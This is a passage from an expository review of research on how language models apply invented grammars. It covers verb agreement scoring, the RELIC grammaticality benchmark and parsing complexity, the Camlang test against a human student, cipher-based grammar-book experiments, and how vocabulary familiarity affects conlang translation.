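The gap between the two methods is also some indirect evidence about agreement. On the shortest sentences, GPT-5 scored 0.489 on exact match and 0.384 on bag of words, so about 79% of its accepted translations had the stored verb forms. If it had picked endings at random, at most about a third of sentences with one verb would have matched. If the stored translations have correct agreement, GPT-5 must have used the subject to choose at least some of its endings.

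The other 21% may not be mistakes, because the subject does not always determine the ending. If a noun looks the same in the singular and the plural, a model can only guess between *toro* and *toron*. The published averages don't show whether GPT-5 chose correctly whenever the sentence gave it enough information or made some real agreement errors.

### The high scores without agreement

Without agreement, GPT-5-mini scored 0.683 with the largest grammar, which is puzzling because it scored far lower in the other experiments. The fairest comparison is with the part of the word-order experiment where both languages used subject–verb–object order, because the agreement experiment also seems to have used the same order for both languages. In that part, with 8,026 rules, GPT-5-mini scored only 0.008 and GPT-5 scored 0.246, compared with GPT-5's 0.729 in the agreement experiment. Sentences were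 of similar length in both experiments.

The rule counts may not mean the same thing in the two experiments. The printed sample grammar has 26 structural rules, so a grammar of 25 rules in total can't have the same structure and a dictionary. Petty and colleagues also say the grammars in their main experiment range from 25 to 10,000 rules, but the results for that experiment run from 57 to 8,037. The stated range matches the agreement experiment instead. The figures from 25 to 10,000 could therefore be settings in the program that generated the grammars, not counts of the rules in each prompt.

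The error rates allow a rough test of whether the dictionary sizes are mislabelled. For a 15-word sentence, GPT-5-mini's score of 0.683 corresponds to an error rate of 2.5% per word. In the word-order experiment, it had nearly the same error rate, 2.4%, with a dictionary of about 800 content words. GPT-5's score of 0.729 corresponds to 2.1%, which would suggest a dictionary of about 1,700 words. If mislabelling were the only cause, the label of 10,000 would have to be far too high, and the estimates from the two models differ. Mislabelled sizes could be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

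Scores from the agreement experiment therefore cannot be compared with scores from the other experiments, even when the number of rules is the same. The four conditions can still be compared with one another if their grammars differ only in agreement, but the published material does not confirm that they do.

### Scoring the verb endings separately

The first check could use an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program would apply the grammar in each prompt to the test sentence, list every translation the grammar allows and look for the stored translation in that list. If it were missing for about 60% of the sentences, the fault would be in the test. If it were always the only translation allowed, the models would be making the mistakes.

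An experimenter could then score the stem and the ending of each verb separately. Suppose that the right translation is *ni torik* and that *fel-* is the stem of another verb:

| Model's translation | Score if any listed form counts | Stem | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ni torik* | 1 | Right | Right |
| *ni toron* | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| *ni tor* | 0 | Right | Missing |
| *ni felik* | 0 | Wrong | Right |

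The current method gives full marks to the agreement error in the second row and none to the vocabulary error in the last. A separate score for endings would be

ending accuracy = verbs with the right ending / verbs whose subject determines the ending.

Taguchi and Sproat (2025) used a similar separation in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*. They had models rewrite English sentences according to the grammar of an invented language, with labels in place of endings, such as "dog-PLUR" for "dogs". Translation Edit Rate divides the number of corrections an output needs by the length of the correct answer. Stem Edit Rate does the same after removing the grammatical labels. If the only error in a two-word answer is a singular label on the verb instead of a plural one, Translation Edit Rate is 0.5 and Stem Edit Rate is 0. The difference between the rates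 reflects errors in grammatical marking, but it includes case and tense as well as agreement.

Another option is to test only the inflected word. *LingGym* (2025) does this with sentences from real languages, leaving out a word and giving the model several options. One sentence in Moloko, a language of Cameroon, means "I see my three goats that you gave to me". DeepSeek-R1 32B, an open model, chose the right verb but the form for "gave to you" instead of "gave to me". That ending marks the recipient, not the subject, but the example shows that scoring one word at a time makes a wrong ending easy to identify.

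Even with better scoring, the current sentences would be an easy test of agreement. Petty and colleagues did not include prepositional phrases in their grammars, and in subject–verb–object order, the subject noun in the sample grammar always comes right before its verb. A model could therefore choose every ending by matching the nearest noun. Subject–object–verb order in the second language would put the object between the subject and the verb, where a model could mistakenly make the verb agree with it.

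The experiment also needs a condition that separates the effect of agreement from the effect of having more verb forms. Each verb could have the same number of endings, but the endings would mark tense in both languages instead of agreeing with the subject. If ending accuracy were just as low for tense, the difficulty would come from the number of forms. If it were lower only for agreement, the difficulty would come from matching the verb to its subject.

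## Recognising sentences: structural rules and reasoning effort

A model can also use the grammar in its prompt to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. *RELIC*, which Petty and colleagues first posted in 2025 and published in July 2026, tests this with randomly generated grammars that contain no agreement. They matter here because they differ in their structural rules as well as their words, whereas the translation experiments seem to have varied little except the dictionary. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, the best of the eight models, was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of structural rules predicted its failures much better than the number of lexical rules.

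### Two hundred random grammars

The words in RELIC are codes such as *t75*, and the phrase types have numbers instead of names. Each structural rule produces exactly two phrases, and each lexical rule one word:

```
S    → NT97 NT1
NT97 → t75
```

A program picked both kinds of rule at random and then removed the ones that no sentence could use. Petty and colleagues generated about 1,000 grammars, with fewer than 500 each of words, phrase types, lexical rules and structural rules. They kept the 200 in which these four numbers were least correlated. The correlation between the numbers of lexical and structural rules was only −0.01, so their effects can be told apart.

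For each grammar, the team aimed for ten grammatical and ten ungrammatical strings at every length from 1 to 50 words. They produced the grammatical strings by following the rules, and the ungrammatical ones by combining words at random and discarding any string that the grammar allowed. They gave the model the whole grammar and one string, let it reason freely, and had it end with "Yes" or "No".

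A model can classify some of these strings correctly without working out their structure. Many grammars can't produce ten strings of every length, so length is a clue to the answer. At the extreme, S always becomes two phrases, so a one-word string is never grammatical. Petty and colleagues consider length fair evidence if the model derives the length limits from the rules, but a bare "No" doesn't show whether it did.

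The random strings are also easy to reject. The team's program can make near misses by slightly changing a grammatical string, but they left these out because the models were already doing badly.

### Structural rules and vocabulary

Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025. They averaged accuracy over grammatical and ungrammatical strings, because several models were strongly biased towards one answer. GPT-4.1-mini answered "yes" to nearly every 50-word string, while GPT-4.1 answered "no" to most strings of any length.

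| Model | Accuracy | Correlation with lexical rules | Correlation with structural rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% | −0.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | −0.02 | −0.57 |
| o4-mini | 59.2% | −0.39 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.1% | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% | −0.37 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 48.8% | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 48.7% | −0.36 | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% | −0.24 | −0.38 |

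The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 2 to 4.5 points, so the order of the middle-ranked models is uncertain. The correlations are between the logarithm of the number of rules and each model's F1 score on each grammar, a measure that penalises a model for nearly always giving the same answer. For o3, the number of structural rules accounts for about 56% of the variation in F1 between grammars (0.75²), and the number of lexical rules for about 5%.

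The correlations are weaker when accuracy replaces F1. For o3, they are −0.40 with structural rules and −0.12 with lexical rules, while for GPT-4.1 they are nearly equal, at −0.27 and −0.28. The finding that structural rules matter more is therefore most secure for o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, the two highest scorers, where it clearly holds on both measures. A model that mostly guesses can't show much effect from either kind of rule.

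The decline is roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the number of structural rules lowers scores by about the same number of points. In Petty and colleagues' regression, o3's score fell by about 24 points for every tenfold increase in rules, or 7 per doubling, on strings of typical length. With close to 500 structural rules, every model scored at or below chance.

In the example language with noun classes, going from two classes to ten raises the number of structural rules from 21 to 85. At o3's rate of decline, a model's score would drop by about 14 points if the extra rules were random. But the extra rules are copies of the same four rules, and the score of a model that used this pattern might drop much less. RELIC can't test this because its rules have no such pattern.

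Even in RELIC, the number of rules in a grammar is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Some grammars were much harder than others of similar size, and the same ones were hard for most of the models.

### What a correct answer requires

The standard way to decide whether a grammar allows a string is chart parsing, which finds the phrases in short stretches of the string and combines them into longer ones. Petty and colleagues illustrate RELIC with a grammar of seven rules:

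```
S → A B     C → t43
A → C D     D → t51
B → E F     E → t66
            F → t72
```

Suppose that the string is *t43 t51 t66 t72*. The lexical rules identify the four words as C, D, E and F. As Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, explain, two neighbouring stretches can then combine if a rule joins their phrase types. The parser doesn't know in advance where a phrase divides, so it has to try every place:

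| Stretch | Places to divide it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–2 | 1 | C and D make A |
| Words 2–3 | 1 | No rule joins D and E |
| Words 3–4 | 1 | E and F make B |
| Words 1–3 | 2 | Nothing |
| Words 2–4 | 2 | Nothing |
| Words 1–4 | 3 | A and B make S |

S covers the whole string, so the answer is "yes". If the first two words change places, no rule joins D and C in that order, so there is no A to combine with B and the answer is "no". In general, the parser must rule out every possible division of the string to establish a "no".

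There were ten divisions to try in this example. In a string of *n* words, there are n − k + 1 stretches of *k* words, each with k − 1 places to divide it. Adding these up for every *k* from 2 to *n* gives

divisions = (n³ − n) / 6.

For each division, the parser may have to check every structural rule. It needs the lexical rules only once for each word. The most it has to do is therefore

checks = structural rules × (n³ − n)/6 + lexical rules × n.

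This is why the standard running time is proportional to the size of the grammar times the cube of the string's length. With 500 rules of each kind and a 50-word string, there are up to 10.4 million checks of structural rules but only 25,000 of lexical rules. This difference may help explain why structural rules were the better predictor of failure. A well-written parser would skip most of these checks by trying only the rules that fit the phrases it has already found.

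A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in a row before it produces each word. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that isn't enough to recognise every context-free language. Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer can do it if it repeats some layers more times as the string gets longer and has extra blank positions to work in. The number of blank positions grows with the sixth power of the string's length for grammars in general, but only with the cube if no sentence has more than one possible structure.

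Models such as o3 take extra steps by writing out their reasoning. Petty and colleagues calculate that the number of reasoning steps must grow in proportion to the size of the grammar and faster than the length of the string.

### Reasoning that gets shorter

As strings got longer, the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the models' responses at first rose more slowly than string length. It peaked early, at around 10% of the maximum allowed, and then fell.

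Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 read the responses of the three GPT-4.1 models and sort them by strategy. A response counted as rule-based if it gave a full derivation or properly showed that none existed, and as heuristic if it relied on a general impression of the string or the grammar. The share of rule-based responses fell steeply at about the same lengths as the number of tokens did. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also switched to guessing, and call this behaviour "quiet quitting".

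Some responses show that the models could use a valid method. GPT-4.1-mini correctly derived the five-word string *t30 t24 t24 t23 t4* by listing all four places to divide it and then applying one rule three times in a row. By contrast, the small DeepSeek model was right to reject one string, but its reason was that the string didn't contain *t27*, a word that wasn't in the grammar either.

GPT-5 classified strategies imperfectly, matching the researchers' majority verdict on 83% of the 62 responses they also sorted. It may also have accepted derivations that contained mistakes, so the true share of sound reasoning could be lower. But an error rate of about one in six is unlikely to explain such a steep fall, and the token counts don't depend on GPT-5's judgments.

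Some 2026 models also write less on harder problems in mathematics. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the failed attempts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest problems and 73,900 on the hardest. Those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31,300 and 19,900. This doesn't happen with every model or task. Over all its attempts, Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 used far more tokens on problems that require many small steps than on simple ones such as finding the largest number in a list.

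### Too little reasoning, slips or a crowded prompt

Running out of tokens can't explain why the models' accuracy started to fall so early. For most of them, accuracy fell most steeply between 5 and 15 words. A 15-word string has 560 possible divisions, and o3 could write up to 100,000 tokens, which was more than enough to try them all. A 50-word string has about 21,000 divisions, and trying them all at five tokens each would use the entire allowance. For the longest strings, guessing may have been a reasonable choice unless the model could rule out many divisions at once.

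Petty and colleagues didn't force the models to reason for longer, so their results can't show whether short reasoning caused the errors. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested a model with and without written reasoning. The model, Xiaomi's Mimo-V2-flash (2025), had to write programs in an invented programming language with its grammar in the prompt. Written reasoning helped, but it didn't remove the effect of complexity. When the programs had two levels of nesting, 9.5% of them obeyed the grammar without written reasoning and 42% with it. With 20 levels, only 10% did, even with reasoning.

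The same decline could come from small error rates adding up over many steps, as they do over many words in long translations. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 57% chance of completing 560 steps without a mistake, though not every mistake would change the answer. In one response, the small DeepSeek model correctly traced the first word of a string to the rules S → NT97 NT1 and NT97 → *t75*. It then found that NT1 could be the word *t1*, dismissed the possibility that NT1 was a longer phrase, and rejected the string because its second word was not *t1*.

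More evidence of slips comes from Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*. They gave 2025 models 115 problems about formal languages, many of which involve following a simple abstract machine step by step and reporting several values at the end. Giving DeepSeek V3.1 more chances to answer helped much more than giving it more time to reason:

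| DeepSeek V3.1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 12.5% |
| One answer in the longer "thinking" mode | 13.9% |
| Most common of 32 answers | 17.4% |
| At least one of 32 answers correct | 39.1% |

Each answer consists of several specific values, so luck is a less likely explanation for the 39.1% than it would be on yes/no questions, where at least one of 32 guesses would almost always be right. The model could apparently solve many of these problems but rarely got through one without a mistake. Longer reasoning made little difference overall, and the thinking mode did slightly worse on the context-free problems.

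Dong and colleagues conclude that models understand the rules but fail to apply them. They had DeepSeek V3.1 rate the failed answers of seven models from 1 to 5, and the ratings were mostly around 4 for understanding the terms and between 3 and 4 for applying the rules. These ratings are weak evidence, because DeepSeek V3.1 did badly on the same problems and was rating some of its own answers. The results from repeated attempts are more convincing.

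The third possible cause is difficulty finding the right rules in the prompt. RELIC's grammars fit easily into the models' context windows, but the rules are in no helpful order, and each rule a model finds determines which ones it needs next. The weak effect of lexical rules suggests that looking up words was not the main obstacle. But a parser has to look up structural rules far more often, so failures to find them would also show up as an effect of structural rules. The correlations can't separate these failures from mistakes in reasoning. Sorting the structural rules by the phrases they join could test this, because it would make the right rule easier to find without changing the parsing.

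RELIC also doesn't show that vocabulary is unimportant in larger languages. Structural rules mattered more than lexical rules in its grammars, which have at most 500 of each. In Petty and colleagues' translation experiment, most of GPT-5's decline came after the dictionary passed 800 words. Neither study tested thousands of structural rules.

### Training on the answers

Smaller models might fail because they don't understand the task. To check, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned the two Gemma models on RELIC prompts paired with the right answers. They used 100 of the grammars, kept 20% of the data for testing, and repeated the training five times for each model. Accuracy didn't change significantly, so misunderstanding the task was probably not the models' main problem.

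The training examples gave only "Yes" or "No" as answers, with no derivations, so training rewarded the models for answering at once, although a transformer generally needs intermediate steps to parse long strings. The result doesn't show what would happen if the examples included full derivations, which Petty and colleagues suggest trying next.

Another option is to let a model write out its reasoning and reward it when its final answer is correct. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a program that generates problems for this kind of training, including ones about whether a grammar can produce a given string. The program can make the problems harder as the model improves.

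### Later models and tools

The version of RELIC published in July 2026 still has the scores from spring 2025, so it doesn't show what current models can do. The closest later test, in an April 2026 study by Li and colleagues, used models released in 2025. The models judged whether programs obeyed a small grammar in the prompt. The programs had up to ten levels of nesting, and random codes replaced familiar keywords such as "loop". The invalid programs contained specific faults such as mismatched brackets, so they were closer to being valid than RELIC's random strings were.

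| Model | Correct judgements on 200 programs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0% |

Guessing would again give 50%. The best of these scores are well above o3's 70.4% in RELIC, but the two tests are too different for this to measure progress. Li and colleagues' grammar has far fewer structural rules, and its brackets and keywords mark where each phrase begins and ends. Unexpectedly, GPT-5.2 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The models may have differed in how much they reasoned by default, or the result may be partly due to chance, since each score has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points.

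All of these experiments had models work through the rules in words, though an ordinary program can apply them much more easily. In Dong and colleagues' tests, programs solved every problem correctly in under a millisecond, while o3 solved 28% of them and took between 20 and 77 seconds on average, depending on the type of problem. A chart parser takes only a few dozen lines of code, so a model that could write and run one should do far better on RELIC. Its score would then depend on whether it could write a parser and copy the grammar into it accurately, rather than on how well it applied hundreds of rules by itself.

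## Full invented languages, grammar books and human learners

A person and a model can take the same test of an invented language if its grammar is a book written in ordinary prose, whereas few people could apply hundreds of numbered rules to a string of codes. The language can also be one where agreement interacts with sound changes, case and word order. In one such test in 2025, GPT-5 answered 47% of the questions correctly and a linguistics student answered 87%. The results don't show how much of this gap comes from agreement.

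### How Camlang works

In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a language called Camlang for this test. A Cambridge linguistics student who had invented languages before led the design, and three other students from Cambridge and Oxford helped refine it. Every feature of Camlang exists in some natural language, but as far as the team knows, no natural language combines them in this way. The vowels in a word have to match each other, as in Turkish, and consonants change where certain parts of a word meet, as in Celtic languages.

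A Camlang verb takes a suffix that agrees with its subject. Short forms attached to the front of the verb mark its other participants, such as the object, and similar forms on a noun mark its possessor. Sentences usually leave out pronouns, so the suffix on the verb can be the only sign of who is acting.

Sound changes can make all these parts hard to recognise. *Lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". Its seven parts are "you", a linking element, "answer", a marker of ongoing action, a noun-forming ending, a genitive marker and "at". Joining them unchanged would give *lixcéwcemasjur*, but none of the seven keeps its basic form in the actual word.

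Each of the four students translated 207 English sentences over three rounds, and the team revised the grammar wherever the translations exposed a gap. The word overlap between their translations rose from 46 to 63 on a scale of 100. This suggests the rules became clearer, although the translators had also helped to write them. The finished grammar book has about 9,500 words, and the dictionary has 1,511 entries. Only 42 of the entries are recognisable loanwords, such as *rajdiw* for "radio".

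### Forty-seven questions

Liu and colleagues took 50 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, an English test of everyday knowledge, removed or repaired the ambiguous ones, and translated the remaining 47 into Camlang. Each question has six options, including "none of the above", so random guessing would get about 17% right. The models either received the full text of the grammar book and dictionary in the prompt or searched them as files. They answered the English versions without the book or dictionary.

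| | English | Camlang, searching files | Camlang, full text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 21% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 91% | 26% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | – | 40% |
| o3 | 98% | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 43% | 47% |
| Linguistics student | 91% | – | 87% |

The abstract gives GPT-5's English score as 98%, but in the detailed results that score belongs to o3.

The human baseline is one first-year linguistics student at Oxford, who worked from the Camlang grammar book and dictionary without lessons. The student took about 11 minutes per question, or nearly nine hours in total, compared with 17.5 seconds each for the same questions in English. The result shows that the book contains enough information to answer most of the questions, but not how well people in general would do. Someone without training in linguistics might well give up.

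GPT-5's score on 47 questions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the choice of questions does not explain its 40-point gap from the student. The length of the dictionary probably does not either, because in Petty and colleagues' translation experiments, GPT-5 got about nine in ten sentences completely right with 800 content words and more than half right with 4,000.

### Right answers without the grammar

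A model can choose the right option without understanding the sentence. Suppose that it works out a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest from six options. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/6.

GPT-5 scored 47%, which gives a *k* of about 36%, so around 5 of its 22 correct answers could be lucky guesses. The student's *k* is 85%. GPT-4o got 10 answers right, close to the 8 expected from guessing alone.

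Test-takers can also use everyday knowledge instead of grammar. One question, *nosṇa müś ńer. meni myvá ghöt?*, asks what a child who wants to survive has to do. The right option is *e ghöt*, "he needs to eat", and the wrong ones include "he needs to play" and "he needs to fall down". Anyone who has found "child", "live" and "eat" in the dictionary can guess the answer. GPT-4o chose *e ghöt* even though its searches found none of the main words in the question, because the option seemed "a simple and direct match".

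A model could answer this question correctly while ignoring agreement, because the suffix for a third-person singular subject is silent in Camlang and *ghöt* has the same form in every option that contains it.

Liu and colleagues had reviewers read the explanations that accompanied the correct answers. The reviewers judged whether each explanation had the right sentence structure, the right meaning for the question and the right meaning for the options. The number of answers that passed depended on how strict the standard was:

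| Standard for the explanation | GPT-5 | o3 | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct final answer only) | 22 | 22 | 41 |
| No mistakes about meaning, but gaps allowed | 14 | 5 | 32 |
| The same, plus a complete and correct sentence structure | 9 | 3 | 28 |
| Everything complete and correct | 0 | 0 | 26 |

(The models had the full text in the prompt.)

GPT-5's zero in the last row understates how well it interpreted the options. In 20 of its 22 correct answers, it interpreted them correctly but failed the strictest standard because it didn't explain them in full. The results for sentence structure are better evidence. GPT-5 got the structure at least partly right, with no mistakes, in 15 of its 22 correct answers, compared with 38 of 41 for the student. In the other seven, it reached the right answer despite analysing the grammar incorrectly.

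The reviewers didn't examine the wrong answers, so some of them could have come from understanding the grammar but choosing the wrong option. This probably happened rarely, because GPT-5 missed only two of the questions in English and the student missed four.

The reviewers also didn't score word structure separately. The closest evidence comes from o3, which got 22 questions right with the full text but only 13 when it had to search the files. Liu and colleagues think this is because the dictionary lists stems, whereas the questions contain altered forms. For example, a search for *ghöt* fails because the stem is listed as *xöt*. GPT-5 got only two fewer questions right when it had to search, so either it handled these changes better or its main difficulties had other causes.

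An experimenter could test this directly, because the team has already split the words of every question into their parts. If a model scored about 96% with the split version, its difficulty would be recognising the parts of words. To test agreement, the questions would need options such as "I need to eat" and "he needs to eat", where only the verb's suffix shows which is right.

### Explanations or examples

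When a grammar book helps a model, the model may be learning from the book's translated example sentences rather than from its explanations of grammar.

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, describe how this question became a dispute over Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test in which models translated 100 sentences using word lists, excerpts from a Kalamang grammar book, translated sentences or a combination of these. In 2024, Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated sentences from its explanations and concluded that the explanations had no significant advantage over the translations.

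Marmonier and colleagues think removing the examples from the book may have confused the models. To rule out earlier exposure to the language as well, they made new languages by enciphering French and Latin.

In each language, a given French letter always becomes the same letter or pair of letters. In one language, *cheval* ("horse") becomes *jeugzorc* and its irregular plural *chevaux* becomes *jeugzorvàt*. The words no longer look French, but the plural is still irregular. In some languages, a second cipher reverses all the characters in a sentence, which turns suffixes into prefixes and puts the last word first.

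The test covers 14 grammatical features or combinations of features, with 100 items for each. Every item has its own cipher, so the 1,400 items look like 1,400 different languages. Some items test agreement across several words. In *les croix que nous avons choisies*, "the crosses that we chose", the participle *choisies* is feminine and plural to match *croix*, although *nous* ("we") is closer. The Latin items include adjectives that match their nouns in case and number.

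For each item, the model received dictionary entries alone, the entries plus the relevant part of the grammar book, or the entries plus only the translated examples from that part. A better score with the full text than with only the examples would mean that the explanations helped. The tests covered both directions of translation, with and without written reasoning, among other variations, for a total of 33,600 prompts.

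The choice of test words makes the comparison more precise. The book explains that French nouns ending in *-al* usually have a plural in *-aux*, gives *journaux* ("newspapers") as an example, and lists *bal* and *carnaval* among the exceptions, which take *-s*. A model can copy *journaux* from the example, but it would get *bal* wrong if it followed the examples instead of the explanation. Most of the test words don't appear in the book, so the model has to work out which rule applies.

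Marmonier and colleagues found that models have a measurable ability to learn from explanations, but this ability declines as the grammar becomes more complex. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on worked examples of the reasoning for the French-based languages. Its translations improved considerably, but the gains carried over poorly to more complex features and unfamiliar kinds of grammar.

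The two conclusions are compatible. A model may learn an exception from a sentence of explanation, while a few pages of translated text are just as helpful as explanations for translating ordinary sentences. For agreement, explanations should matter most when the examples lack the noun class or verb form that a sentence needs. The cipher experiment also has a weakness, because its grammar is still mostly French and an explanation might help by prompting the model to use a rule it had already learned.

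### Word order and marking

Taguchi and Sproat's tests also show how much a little extra help can matter. Models rewrote English sentences to fit an invented grammar, using labels in place of endings and changing one feature at a time, such as word order or case marking. In a second version of the test, the models then received a summary of the whole grammar with four worked examples and could correct their answers.

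Taguchi and Sproat measured errors in word order and in grammatical marking separately. The marking score compares each word with the closest word in the model's output, wherever it is in the sentence. These are the average error rates over nine invented grammars:

| Model | Word order, without → with the summary and examples | Marking, without → with the summary and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8% → 12.6% | 47.6% → 16.7% |
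| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% → 18.0% | 47.6% → 24.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% → 26.3% | 41.7% → 24.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.6% → 35.7% | 46.3% → 33.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.7% → 62.8% | 47.8% → 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% → 69.9% | 66.7% → 66.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved greatly, but the models received the summary and the examples together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The two smallest OpenAI models hardly benefited.

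The marking score combines agreement with case, tense, number, definiteness and other features. The most difficult of the nine grammars shows why a separate score for agreement would be useful. In that grammar, "The children played in the park" should have the label ABS (absolutive, the case for the subject of a verb without an object) on "children", and the verb should carry a matching label, 3PLABS. With the examples, the models produced:

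| Model | Case on "children" | Agreement on "play" | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ABS | 3PLABS | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ABS | 3PLABS | Yes |
| GPT-5 | ABS | 3PLABS | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ERG | 3PLERG | Yes, but both have the wrong case |
| GPT-5-mini | ABS | Plural and third person, no case | Partly |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | None | No marking at all |

Gemini 2.5 Flash made the verb agree with its subject but wrongly chose the ergative case, which marks the subject of a verb that has an object. The marking score counts this as one error on the noun and another on the verb, so a single case mistake also looks like an agreement mistake. GPT-5 got the agreement right but put the verb first instead of last. This is only one sentence, but analysing all 405 this way would show how often each model makes real agreement errors.

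The nine grammars also varied widely in difficulty. The average of the word-order and marking error rates was 28% for a grammar modelled on Welsh and 85% for the hardest, which combines unusual word order, case prefixes and many kinds of marking. Taguchi and Sproat found more word-order errors in grammars with rare basic orders. Petty and colleagues found no such disadvantage for GPT-5 with a small grammar, perhaps because their formal rules specified exactly where each phrase should go.

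### Learning a pattern from examples alone

People can also learn an invented language without any explanation. Psychologists have studied this for decades. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated three of the psychologists' experiments with GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models. The models saw examples in the prompt and then answered questions about new examples.

The word-structure experiment, originally by Schuler and colleagues, uses nine invented nouns. In one version, five of them form the plural with *-ka*, as in *mawgka*, and the other four each have their own ending. In the other version, three take *-ka* and six are exceptions. Learners then give the plurals of six new nouns. A learner who had adopted *-ka* as a rule would use it for all six.

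| | *-ka* with five regular nouns | *-ka* with three regular nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals in the examples | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

Adults and o3-mini used *-ka* about as often as they had encountered it. The ending was common even when only three nouns were regular, because those three occurred most often. Children treated *-ka* as a rule when most nouns took it and largely avoided it when most did not. GPT-4o's use of *-ka* also depended strongly on the number of regular nouns, but it used the ending much less than children did when most nouns were regular.

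Individual attempts varied widely around the averages. Some adults used *-ka* for every new noun and others hardly used it, and o3-mini's 15 runs in each version split similarly. When Ma and Xu asked how it had chosen its answers, o3-mini identified *-ka* as the regular ending in 10 of the 15 runs with five regular nouns and in 7 of the 15 with three, while GPT-4o never identified it. In some runs, o3-mini therefore found a rule and applied it to new words, although the average alone could suggest that it was only matching frequencies.

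A plural ending on a noun depends on the noun's own number, so it is not agreement. The second experiment, by Valian and Coulson, comes closer to testing agreement. Each sentence has two phrases, each made up of a short marker followed by a longer word. The marker must match that word's class, much as a Swahili prefix matches a noun. In one version, *alt deech erd hift* is grammatical and *alt hift erd deech* is not.

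After 24 examples, people and models judged 96 sentences, half of them grammatical. People quickly learned that markers come first, but they found it harder to learn which marker goes with which words. They improved with practice when the language had only two markers and each one therefore appeared more often.

Neither model improved during the test. GPT-4o rejected every ungrammatical sentence but accepted only about 60% of the grammatical ones, for an accuracy of about 80%. O3-mini rejected nearly everything, so it scored little better than 50%. In many runs, its written explanations described comparing each sentence with the examples and rejecting any that didn't match.

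Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a learner had grasped the two classes. Each version of the language has only 12 correct phrases, and the 24 training sentences contain 48 phrases, so a learner could memorise all 12. Hobbs and McCoy avoided this problem by keeping some noun–verb pairs out of training. The same change here would make the experiment a much better test of agreement.

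In the third experiment, people and models learned which sequences of letters were allowed, with feedback after every answer. Like the people, both models improved as they went along and did better on the simpler grammar. The models could therefore learn from examples in the prompt, but the feedback may have been important.

### Vocabulary that resembles known languages

Models also use vocabulary from other languages when they work with a new one. Jeong and colleagues' study of 21 existing invented languages shows how much this can help. In Interlingua, "All human beings are born free" is *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*, which a model that knows English and Italian can largely guess. A model has no such clues in Kotava, whose words were invented from scratch.

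Copying the English sentence into the answer would earn some credit in a language like Interlingua, so Jeong and colleagues subtracted the score from copying. What remained, in chrF++ points out of 100, was:

| Models | Into English, familiar vocabulary | Into English, new vocabulary | From English, familiar vocabulary | From English, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models | 20.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 | −1.8 |
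| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 33.8 | 31.1 | 22.6 | 15.6 |

Familiar vocabulary greatly helped the open models. It raised the two proprietary models' scores by only about 3 points when they translated into English and 7 points when they translated from English.

The proprietary models may still need to know the words. Languages such as Klingon have dictionaries and translated texts online, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash may have learned much of the vocabulary in training. Both translated "A woman is reading" into perfect Klingon with no dictionary in the prompt. None of the ten open models could, and one repeated the same word five times.

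Further training can largely remove the disadvantage of new vocabulary. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about a million tokens of each of eight languages. Its score for translation from English rose from 7.9 to 56.5 into Klingon and from 58.3 to 70.8 into Interlingua. These scores don't separate agreement from vocabulary, but they show why a test of agreement needs unfamiliar words. Otherwise, a model that recognises half the vocabulary may look as if it has learned the grammar.

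### Disguising a real language

Another way to remove familiar vocabulary is to disguise the spelling of a real language. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives words or sentences with their translations, and the solver must work out the grammar and apply it to new ones.

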